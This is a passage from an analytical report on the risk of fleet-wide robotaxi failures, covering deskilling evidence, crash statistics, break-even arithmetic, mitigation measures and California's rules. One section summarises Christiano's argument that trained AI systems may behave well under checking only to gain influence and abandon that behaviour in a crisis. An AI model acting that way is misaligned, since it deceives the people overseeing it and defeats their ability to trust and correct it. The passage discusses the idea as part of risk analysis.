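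The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but not for every difference this might have caused. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than the doctors had found without it in the first. That difference was not statistically significant, but it makes a change in the patients or the workload more plausible. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) also points out that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how many adenomas they find.

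A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. For the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the patients also differed, and after adjustment there was no significant change. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

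Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days but not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A drop in attention might therefore disappear once people know that they have to manage alone. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it much.

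A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline, and the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". The study lasted three years, and the doctors could have improved for other reasons during that time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence for lost skill preliminary because it comes from single or weakly designed studies.

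The Polish comparison has a weaker design but is more relevant to a sudden outage, because people don't have weeks to readjust and still expect the automation to be there when the outage begins.

### Roads that need the automation to work

Engineers can also remove the fallback on purpose by designing a road that only cooperating machines can use, such as one where cars follow each other very closely. In a public test near San Diego in 1997, eight automated cars drove about 6.5 metres apart at highway speed, though current robotaxi services do not do this.

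If cars 5 metres long travel 6 metres apart at 30 metres per second (67 mph), one lane carries about 9,800 cars an hour, compared with 1,700 if drivers leave a two-second gap. At that speed, if a car brakes hard and the one behind brakes equally hard t seconds later, the second car needs a gap of at least 30t metres to avoid a collision. The rest of the gap is the safety margin.

| How the following car learns of the braking | Delay | Gap needed | Margin with a 6-metre gap |
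|---|---|---|---|
| Radio message from the car ahead | 0.1 s | 3 m | 3 m |
| Its own sensors | 0.5 s | 15 m | −9 m |
| A human driver | 1.5 s | 45 m | −39 m |

A negative margin means that the cars collide if the first one brakes to a stop. If just one car stops sending messages, the car behind it loses its margin. If all the radios fail, the cars can stay safe at the same spacing by slowing to 12 metres per second, but the lane then carries only about 3,900 cars an hour. Human drivers would have to slow to 4 metres per second, and the lane would carry 1,300. A city that had given up lanes it no longer seemed to need would have no room for the rest of the traffic.

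A second design removes traffic signals. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008), Dresner and Stone proposed that each car reserve its path through a junction. The car sends a request to a computer at the junction, listing the sections of road it will occupy and when. If no other car has reserved them for those times, the computer confirms and the car crosses without stopping. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) reports that in Dresner and Stone's simulations this drastically reduced delays compared with traffic lights, as long as traffic was balanced and every vehicle was automated.

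*Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, 2012) points out that the method also assumes every car can keep to its booked path. A burst tyre is enough to break that assumption. At an ordinary junction, the cross traffic would be waiting at a red light. With this method, suppose cars from different directions cross the same spot every half second at 15 metres per second, and one stops dead on it. The next three cars are 7.5, 15 and 22.5 metres away. If they get a radio warning within 0.1 seconds and brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared, they each need about 18 metres to stop, so the first two can't stop in time. If they have to detect the obstacle with their own sensors, they need about 24 metres, and the third can't stop either.

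Dresner and Stone studied such failures in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* and proposed warning the other cars immediately. They argue that the system could still make roads safer overall, even if each crash were worse, because it would prevent so many ordinary crashes. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address how traffic would move if the booking computers failed and the city had no signals to go back to.

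Designers can restore the margin by spacing the cars out. In the example, every approaching car could stop in time if the cars crossed about 1.2 seconds apart, but then only 3,000 an hour could cross the spot instead of 7,200. Designers would also have to allow for cars that never joined the scheme. According to ASU News' *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (2020), Aviral Shrivastava of Arizona State University expects driverless and human-driven cars to share the roads for a long time, and his laboratory has designed a junction management method that allows for misbehaving vehicles.

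### Leaving a city without a car

An evacuation is the hardest test of a city's fallback, because nearly everyone needs transport at once. Boswell and Riggs (2017), in *Could Autonomous Vehicles Save Lives in Disasters?*, argue that driverless cars could help. They imagine a wildfire at night in which the cars go to every threatened home, wake the family with their horns and choose a route around the flames. They also point to Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,400 people in New Orleans in 2005, many of whom had no way to leave. People who cannot drive or afford a car would gain the most from such a service.

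Boswell and Riggs envision cars that can drive in all conditions, including on dirt roads and through smoke, and communicate by satellite when the mobile network fails. Today's robotaxis are designed to operate only in certain places and conditions, and Waymo has paused its service during floods. The company could have good reasons to withdraw its cars in a disaster, but residents would lose their transport when they needed it most. A power cut could also prevent the fleet from recharging between trips.

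Even a working fleet may be too small for an evacuation. Suppose 10,000 households without cars have to leave, each needs one robotaxi, and the drive to safety takes 45 minutes each way. A fleet of 1,000 would need ten rounds, so the last household would arrive after about 14 hours. If half the fleet stopped working, it would arrive after more than 29 hours. With two or three people in each household, 100 buses with 50 seats each could move everyone in about seven hours, if the city still had the buses and people to drive them.

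Residents without cars would therefore need to know where to find a bus and whether it takes wheelchairs or pets. Those who can't walk to a stop would need someone to fetch them. Lending people cars would not help those without a licence. Police also cannot drive away an abandoned robotaxi that has no steering wheel, such as Zoox's.

Boswell and Riggs concede that relying on automated evacuation could worsen a disaster if the system failed. They still expect automation to improve on present arrangements, which already fail even though most households have a car. But the households in their comparison can still drive themselves if no robotaxi comes, which many could not do after years of dependence.

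A committee that advised the US Department of Transportation raised this problem in late 2024. According to Smith, it recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" and a study of what "potential skill or labor loss" would mean for evacuations. The department has since disbanded the committee. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for "mass dependence on AVs", lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. They want the planning to involve developers, regulators and especially local officials, who often know the most about these problems but have the least power over them.

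### Christiano's argument about correlated failure

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how dependence on automation could leave a whole society unable to recover. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies and governments hand more and more work to trained AI systems because the systems are useful.
2. Training favours systems that perform well when people check them. Some may perform well only because this gains them influence, and people may be unable to tell which ones.
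3. Society becomes so dependent on these systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then pushes some systems outside the conditions they trained for. Their failures disturb other systems, which also fail. Those that behaved well to gain influence no longer have a reason to.

Driving systems have provided no example of the second step so far, but a city could lose its transport without it. Dependence and a shared trigger would be enough. The spreading failures in the last step resemble the Iberian blackout, but Spain could draw on neighbouring grids to recover. A city without robotaxis could likewise borrow buses and drivers from elsewhere. Christiano's conclusion requires failures so widespread that no outside help is available.

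Dependence removes the fallback only if people let it decay, and they often don't when a system fails visibly. American hospitals test their emergency generators every month. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Stopped robotaxis are a highly visible failure, and China halted new permits for months after the Wuhan outage.

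The objection is strongest where the fallback is cheap. A generator costs little compared with a hospital, but a reserve of taxis with paid drivers could cost as much as the service it backs up. Satellite navigation worked so well that the United States saw Loran-C, a network of radio stations that could have served as a backup, as a waste of money and closed it in 2010.

Visible failures also have to happen often enough to keep people in practice. American pilots lose the right to fly on instruments alone if they go more than six months without practice, according to Casner and colleagues. Wuhan's robotaxis had run for years before their first reported mass outage.

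## Weighing fewer crashes against rare city-wide failures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about 183 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 1,024 such crashes over the same distance in the same places. A city that turned these cars away because they might someday all stop at once would give up the everyday benefit of fewer injury crashes.

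### Waymo's crash record

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges are rough and account for chance variation in Waymo's own count, but not for uncertainty in the human figure. Waymo estimates that figure from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the number of injury crashes because about 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. It includes crashes that other drivers caused.

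The improvement is largest where human drivers lose control or misjudge a junction. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with 72 for the human benchmark, and 15 crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has independently checked Waymo's crash record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent range 60 to 75), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (range 68 to 89).

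Waymo supplied both the mileage and its own crash reports, so the study checks Waymo's analysis more than its data. The other American operators publish too little mileage data for such a comparison. This evidence doesn't cover Zoox, Tesla or Baidu's Apollo Go.

The two comparisons differ most on San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its figure by almost half. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city. The IIHS figures imply 76 per cent fewer, based on only five Waymo crashes, and 35 per cent fewer police-reportable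 crashes of all kinds. Both methods show Waymo's cars crashing less often than human drivers, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

Injuries fell partly because driverless cars sometimes travel empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless cars' crashes, 44 per cent of those where the driverless car had people aboard, and 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash hurt someone, but they don't explain why Waymo's cars crash less often. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 per cent.

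The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a comparison with how people actually drive, but accept that it is also legitimate to compare with how well they could drive. Waymo has tried a different, harder test, comparing its cars with human-driven cars from recent model years, which have better safety equipment. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these newer cars.

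The improvement is smaller in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these with injuries, and human drivers would have been in 169. Cars that stop unexpectedly should do badly here. Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. Even so, in the IIHS study, other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven ones, though that difference could be chance.

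These statistics leave out harm that involves no collision. If a patient had died because a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout, that death would not appear in them.

### Why nobody can compare deaths yet

Nobody died in the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over the same 50 million miles in the same areas, so drivers no safer than average would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

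At the same human rate, drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, there would be a 6 per cent chance that drivers with the human rate would be in two or fewer. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it publishes deaths and serious injuries together.

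Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, none of the crashes happened. When the software replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent of them. This makes a large reduction in deaths plausible, but the company ran the test itself, and the results depend on how accurately the simulation models the other driver's reactions.

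### Human drivers also fail together

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. The same complaint applies to systemic risk, because human drivers can also crash more at the same time. They drive in the same weather, and many of them drink on the same evenings. Traffic deaths in the United States began to soar when the pandemic started in 2020 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026), and the death rate per mile rose by about a fifth that year although people drove less.

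Human drivers can also bring a whole region to a halt. In September 2005, more than two million people fled Hurricane Rita on the Texas coast. Traffic out of Houston stood still for hours, and many cars ran out of fuel. About 100 people died in the evacuation, 23 of them in a bus fire. The San Francisco blackout would have caused jams even without robotaxis.

Automation removes some of these shared causes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Teoh as saying that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, "to our knowledge, they don't speed". An operator can also correct a fault in every car within days, which isn't possible for a human problem like drunk driving.

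The comparison has limits, though, because a shared cause usually makes human crashes more frequent without affecting most trips, while a server outage can stop every car in a fleet. If a storm tripled the rate of police-reported crashes to about 12 per million miles, only about one in 16,000 five-mile trips would end in such a crash.

People also respond to the same problem in different ways. During the blackout, a resident of San Francisco's Mission District saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home. He told Fortune that his Uber driver "had to swerve through them to pick me up". Some drivers make such a situation worse, but if there is space on the road, enough of them find a way through to keep some traffic moving.

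The roads out of Houston were full, and improvising helped little. Robotaxis would have been stuck in that jam too. A city that adopts them still faces most of the ways human traffic breaks down, at least while people drive most of the cars. It also takes on the failures that come from shared software, servers and staff.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can put the two kinds of harm on one scale. Suppose human drivers would cause L deaths a year over the distance a fleet drives. The fleet prevents a share s of those deaths, and has a disastrous failure once every T years on average. The failure cancels the gain if it kills

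D = L × s × T

In 2025, 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads, according to an early estimate by NHTSA (2026). At that rate, 11 people would die in a billion miles of driving a year. If driverless cars prevent 80 per cent of those deaths, they save 8.8 lives a year, so a failure that happens once every 20 years would have to kill 176 people to cancel the gain.

Waymo does not yet drive a billion miles a year. At its present mileage per car, it would need 15,000 to 20,000 cars to do so, which is close to the number it aims to have by the end of 2027.

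| Share of deaths prevented | Lives saved per year | Break-even deaths, failure every 5 years | Every 20 years | Every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 11 | 44 | 110 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 28 | 110 | 275 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 44 | 176 | 440 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 52 | 209 | 523 |

The choice of official death rate matters less than these assumptions. Using the 2024 rate of 1.19 raises the 176 to 190. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would lower the 176 to 158, but that quarter usually has a low rate. The 80 per cent figure is much less certain, because it comes from injuries and nobody has measured it for deaths.

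The stopped cars in San Francisco and Wuhan are not known to have caused any deaths. A stoppage on an ordinary day would probably cause far fewer than 176. If it delayed 400 ambulance calls and one patient in 50 died because of the delay, eight people would die.

An earthquake could bring the deaths from a fleet failure much closer to the number prevented by fewer crashes. If 5,000 people were badly injured and blocked streets raised the share who died by 4 percentage points, 200 more would die. The US Geological Survey has put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area at 72 per cent over 30 years, or about one every 24 years on average. Not every such earthquake would injure so many people or stop a robotaxi fleet. But an earthquake could itself cause the fleet to fail, so multiplying the two small probabilities would understate the chance of both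 happening together.

A faulty update or an intruder could also make moving cars crash instead of stopping them. In a fleet of 20,000, one death for every 114 cars would be enough to reach 176.

The margin may shrink as a fleet grows. Lives saved rise in proportion to miles driven, while the harm from a failure could rise faster, because a city that depends on robotaxis has fewer alternatives. Nobody knows how quickly the harm would grow, but suppose a failure kills 20 people when the fleet drives a billion miles a year, and the death toll grows with the square of the mileage. The failure would then cancel the gain at 8.8 billion miles a year. People drove about 46 billion miles in 2024 on the surface streets of the Los Angeles area alone, according to the mileage data that Teoh and colleagues used.

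A single city also gets only part of the benefit. If 15 cities share the billion miles equally, each saves about 0.6 lives a year, or 12 over 20 years. But one city could suffer all the harm from a failure, so its officials have reason to be stricter than an operator that counts the benefits across all cities.

The calculation leaves out injuries, and including them would favour the cars. At Waymo's reported rates, a billion miles would mean about 3,100 fewer injury crashes. The calculation also leaves out the time and money people lose in a stoppage.

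### Too few years with large fleets

The crash record can't provide the T in this formula. The rule for deaths per mile also applies to years, so after n comparable years without a failure, the yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n. It would take 60 such years without a failure to show that failures happen no more than once every 20 years.

Few years of Waymo's record are comparable to the present. Its cars drove 0.3 million driverless miles in 2021, 0.5 million in 2022, 9.1 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. About four-fifths of their total has come since the end of 2024. At the present mileage per car, eight to ten cars could drive the 2022 total in a year. Hardly anyone would have noticed if that many cars had all stopped at once, so the lack of disruption in 2022 is no evidence about a fleet of thousands.

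That leaves about two years, including the one with the blackout. If we count the blackout as the only failure, the record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly three failures a year to one in about 80 years.

Pooling data from several cities helps an operator estimate the risk of city-wide failure from some causes. If 15 cities each have a fleet for a year, the operator gets 15 city-years of evidence on how its cars handle local power cuts, but only one year of evidence on faulty updates that reach every city at once.

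In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Adkins argues that these technologies should be judged by millions of miles of data, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video". He is right about crashes, which happen often enough for averages to be informative. But fleet-wide failures are so rare that a single incident can be a large part of the available evidence.

### Whether to deploy, or how

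Waymo argues against waiting for perfect technology. It cites a RAND Corporation study in which releasing a slightly safer system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. The break-even example supports this, since each year without the billion-mile fleet means 8.8 more deaths. In the days after the blackout, Waymo said it was adapting its cars' requests for confirmation to the fleet's current scale. On this view, the blackout exposed a problem the company could fix while it kept operating.

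Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they had trouble. He does not think the driving software failed. In the Cyprus Mail, he calls the blackout "a shot across the bow" and says regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

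Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and used to advise NHTSA, is more concerned with the remote staff. She says they are there for when the system doesn't respond as it should, and that the federal government should therefore make sure operators have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both want to require additional permits for operators whose fleets pass a certain size. The blackout supports this requirement, since Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

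San Francisco's transport and fire officials were worried about robotaxis before the fleets were large. They had flagged dozens of reports of the cars stopping and blocking traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Their crews have to get past a stopped car or move it even if it never hits anything, so crash statistics do little to address their complaint.

IIHS takes a position between these. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), its president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

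Shane Gusman, director of Teamsters California, comes closest to opposing deployment altogether. He called the blackout a warning that handing the roads to autonomous vehicles is "premature and dangerous". His union represents drivers whose jobs are at stake, but he gives much the same reason as Koopman, that blackouts, wildfires and earthquakes are common in California.

The others mostly disagree about the conditions under which fleets should grow. The break-even figure is a poor guide to this because it compares having the fleet, failures included, with having no fleet. A regulator considering a limit has to compare the benefits lost under the limit with the harm it would prevent.

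Suppose a cap on the number of cars in one district reduces the billion-mile fleet's mileage by 5 per cent. The fleet would then save about nine fewer lives over 20 years. The cap would still be worthwhile if it reduced the deaths in a once-in-20-years failure from 50 to 30, even though a failure would have to kill 176 people to cancel the fleet's benefit. If it reduced the deaths only from 50 to 45, the city would be better off without the cap.

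## Measures that limit a fleet-wide failure, and who requires them

A cap on fleet size is one way to limit the harm when many cars fail together. An operator can also release software in stages, enable its cars to move out of traffic on their own, or keep more people ready to help the cars. Each of these measures addresses only some causes of a mass stoppage. California began to require a few of them in 2026, but operators still decide whether to adopt most of them.

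### Releasing changes in stages

A staged rollout lets engineers withdraw a bad release while only a few cars have it, but the first stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. Suppose a new release stops a car once every 1,000 hours of driving. If 30 cars run it around the clock, the first stop comes after about 33 hours on average, but the operator has to wait 100 hours for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The table shows how the wait grows for rarer faults.

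| Fault stops a car once in | Wait with 30 cars | Wait with 300 cars | Stops per day in a fleet of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 car-hours | 4 days | 10 hours | 96 |
| 10,000 car-hours | 6 weeks | 4 days | 10 |
| 100,000 car-hours | 14 months | 6 weeks | 1 |

A fault in the bottom row stops one car a day, so it does little damage to a city's traffic, but it can still be dangerous in other ways. Police cited Waymo's cars 12 times in seven weeks over the school-bus defect. If Waymo had first tried the defective release in 1 per cent of its fleet until it got a citation, it would have waited about 58 weeks, or about six weeks with 10 per cent of the fleet.

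To find a fault that only a blackout triggers, an operator has to recreate the conditions of a blackout, because waiting longer doesn't help. Netflix has run this kind of test since about 2011, using a program that randomly shuts down its servers during working hours to check that the service keeps running. A robotaxi company could cut the connection to a few dozen cars on quiet streets at night, or send its remote staff a simulated surge of requests.

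Releasing updates in stages also delays repairs. Waymo's school-bus fix took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and until then the remaining cars kept the defect. An operator that has found a security hole may not be able to wait that long. Map changes are even harder to stage, because notice of a new road closure is useful only if every car receives it quickly. CrowdStrike had exempted its small data files from staging for much the same reason, and began releasing them in stages after the 2024 crash.

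### Dividing the city between operators

A city with two robotaxi companies is less likely to lose all its robotaxis at once than a city with one. Suppose a single company runs 1,000 cars and its system fails on one day in a thousand. If two companies run 500 cars each, and their systems fail just as often but independently, the city loses half its robotaxis on about two days in a thousand. It loses all of them on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. The average number of stopped cars per day is the same in both cases.

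The result assumes that failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for software in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random ones.

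Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in slightly under 1 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and several programmers had mishandled the same ones, such as those in which three points lay on a straight line.

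Supporters of writing software in several versions objected that results from students working on a small exercise didn't apply to professional projects with stricter methods. Knight and Leveson had shown that engineers can't calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates together. They had not claimed that extra versions were useless, and in a follow-up, three programs that voted on the answer still failed much less often than a single program.

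If two robotaxi systems also failed together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, the city in the example would lose both about once in 270 years. Shared suppliers and infrastructure could matter more. If a tenth of each company's failures came from a cause that stopped both, such as the loss of the mobile network, the city would lose its whole service about once in 27 years. A city that wants the protection of a second operator therefore has to ask which network, lidar and map suppliers the two share.

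A second operator also has drawbacks. Dispatchers have two hotlines to call, and if one company's cars stop, the other's 500 cars cannot carry everyone who had booked them. If the second company's cars crash more often, the city accepts more injuries every year in return for fewer complete stoppages.

### Leaving the lane without a connection

If Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost contact with its servers, they needed a way to reach the roadside without a connection. That would have been difficult on the elevated ring roads, where a car may have to drive to the next exit to find a safe place for a passenger to get out. Designers have to decide how long a car may keep driving without a connection. If cars pull over after a few seconds, a brief interruption sends the whole fleet to the roadside. Letting them finish their trips avoids this, but for several minutes nobody can tell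 them about a fire or order them to halt. An operator could give cars a list of parking places in each district, and update it while they are connected, so that they do not all look for the same space.

This measure would not have cleared the junctions in San Francisco, because the cars there had a connection and were waiting for an answer. A time limit could cover that case. After two minutes without an answer, for instance, a car would look for a place to pull over, as it would if the network had failed. The software would still have to determine that the move was safe, and some cars at the front of a dark junction would have nowhere to pull over.

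### Fewer requests, or more people to answer them

Waymo's main remedy for dark traffic signals is to reduce how often its cars request help from remote agents. The effect depends strongly on the size of the reduction. In the earlier example of 800 cars and 20 agents, each car needed help after every 4 minutes of driving during a blackout, and 80 per cent of the fleet was stopped at any moment. If better software halves the requests, each car drives for 8 minutes between them, and 60 per cent of the fleet is still stopped. If it removes four-fifths of them, the agents can just about keep up, and 4 per cent is stopped.

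Reducing the number of confirmation requests also removes checks. Waymo's cars requested confirmation because crossing against unseen traffic is dangerous. A change that keeps a thousand cars moving could cause a few more collisions, and no published figures show how often an agent's answer prevents a mistake. A mode built for blackouts also does not reduce requests during a flood or in a crowd.

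The operator can add agents instead, but a reserve large enough for the worst hour is expensive. The 800 cars would need 89 agents in the blackout, 69 more than the company has on duty. Filling those extra posts around the clock would take about 290 people. If each person costs $60,000 a year and each car gives 125 rides a week, roughly Waymo's average, the reserve would add about $3.30 to every ride. Staff on call at home would cost less, but they would have to start work within minutes, because in the example 460 cars are already stopped after five minutes.

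One reserve could serve 15 cities for about 22 cents a ride, provided that only one city needs it at a time. That is a reasonable way to prepare for local power cuts, but if a bad update reached every city on the same evening, each would get only a fifteenth of the help it needs.

### Moving cars by hand

According to SFMTA, a San Francisco firefighter who finds a robotaxi in the way first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release the controls to the firefighter, who drives it out of the way.

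Emergency crews can remove one car at a fire, but if each car takes two people ten minutes, clearing 100 cars takes about 33 hours of staff time, on an evening when crews have other work. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from the morning of the blackout, 58 per cent more than usual. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives accepted at the March 2026 hearing that the company relied too much on emergency crews to remove its cars.

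Crews also can't drive a car that has a flat battery or no steering wheel. Any method that lets a firefighter quickly take control of a car needs protection against unauthorized use.

### Limiting the number of cars

Capping fleet size is the only measure here that leaves fewer cars blocking the road whatever causes the failure, but it also leads to the most lost trips and extra crashes. A fixed cap applies equally to well-prepared and badly prepared operators.

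A regulator could tie the limit to the number of staff instead. If a car drives for D minutes between requests in an emergency and each answer takes S minutes, c agents can on average keep up with

N = c(D/S + 1)

cars. In the blackout example, D is 4 and S is 0.5, so each agent can look after nine cars, and the company with 20 agents could run 180. If its software removed four-fifths of the requests, each agent could look after 41 cars and the company could run 820. An operator could therefore earn a larger fleet by hiring staff or by improving its software.

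The numbers in this example are invented, and a regulator would need real ones. Waymo had about 43 cars per agent on duty in February 2026, a ratio that would be manageable on a normal day but far too high in the example's blackout. To set a sensible limit, someone outside the company has to know how often its cars send help requests when traffic signals fail, which Waymo treats as a trade secret.

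### What Waymo changed after the blackout

In January 2026, Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that it had set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals, so that staff could react sooner. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out. Waymo said this gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

By the hearing in March, Waymo had also adjusted its driving system, given its hotline staff more training, and created a way to sort problems by urgency. The last change addresses the weakness Smith suspected in the industry, that companies answer requests in a poor order. Waymo's representatives would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would be able to respond faster.

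The blackout mark is the most promising of these changes because it reduces the demand that overwhelmed the staff. Its success depends on how soon Waymo applies it. In December 2025, the company suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and in the example most of the harm occurs within ten minutes. Waymo has not published what share of requests the mark removes, so outsiders can't tell whether it is closer to half or four-fifths.

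San Francisco's later mass stoppages did not test it, because crowds trapped the cars on 4 July 2026 and floodwater stopped them on 18 November. They did test how Waymo handles emergencies in general. Waymo reduced its fleet before the November storm, and fewer cars seem to have been stuck than in July. The company may have learned to act earlier, though a storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

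### California's vehicle rules

California regulates robotaxis through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them.

California's legislature passed AB 1777, a law on driverless cars and emergencies, in 2024. On 28 April 2026 the state's DMV adopted regulations that implement the law and tighten the DMV's permit rules, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency duties began on 1 July. The table compares the main provisions of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* with what happened in the San Francisco blackout, before those provisions applied.

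| Provision | Car or fleet | In the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds | Fleet, because all the cars share these staff | Would have ruled out the long waits on hold |
| The company must order its cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's message | Fleet | The company could comply while its cars stayed stuck |
| Cars must have a backup communications network | Fleet | Connection seems to have held |
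| After a dangerous system failure, a car must be able to stop safely, out of the lane "to the extent practicable" | Car | May not have applied to cars waiting for an answer |
| New areas, road types or higher speeds need approval | Car | Would not have limited the number of cars |
| The DMV can order a company to run fewer cars | Fleet | Available after a problem |

The two-minute rule requires a company only to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed its wording to match the statute after companies objected that the draft went further than the law. The DMV's announcement says that cars already inside the zone must exit, and that a company that violates the rule can lose part of its permit. But a car that is waiting for its own answer, or is behind another that is, may be unable to follow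 the order.

After a call is answered, the car still has to be removed. The rules also require staff who can stop the car, let an emergency worker move it, or move it as that worker directs, but they set no deadline for removing it.

To get a permit, a company has to test its cars for 50,000 miles on public roads and describe its "safety case", the structured argument and evidence that its system is safe. The description covers operational safety and AI safety, among other things, so a careful official could ask about fleet-wide failure. The test miles provide little evidence about that kind of failure. At 15 mph, 50,000 miles take about 3,300 hours, which gives a 96 per cent chance of finding a fault that stops a car once every 1,000 hours on average. But testing a few cars can't show what happens when 800 cars request help at once.

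The permit rules also list the changes that require a company to apply again. The list includes a new model of car and an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph. It does not include a new software release or a larger fleet, so a company could go from 1,000 cars to 10,000 on the same streets without a new application.

When the DMV finds a problem, it can reduce a fleet's number of cars, operating area or hours. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The department used this emergency power in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways over the construction-zone incidents. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

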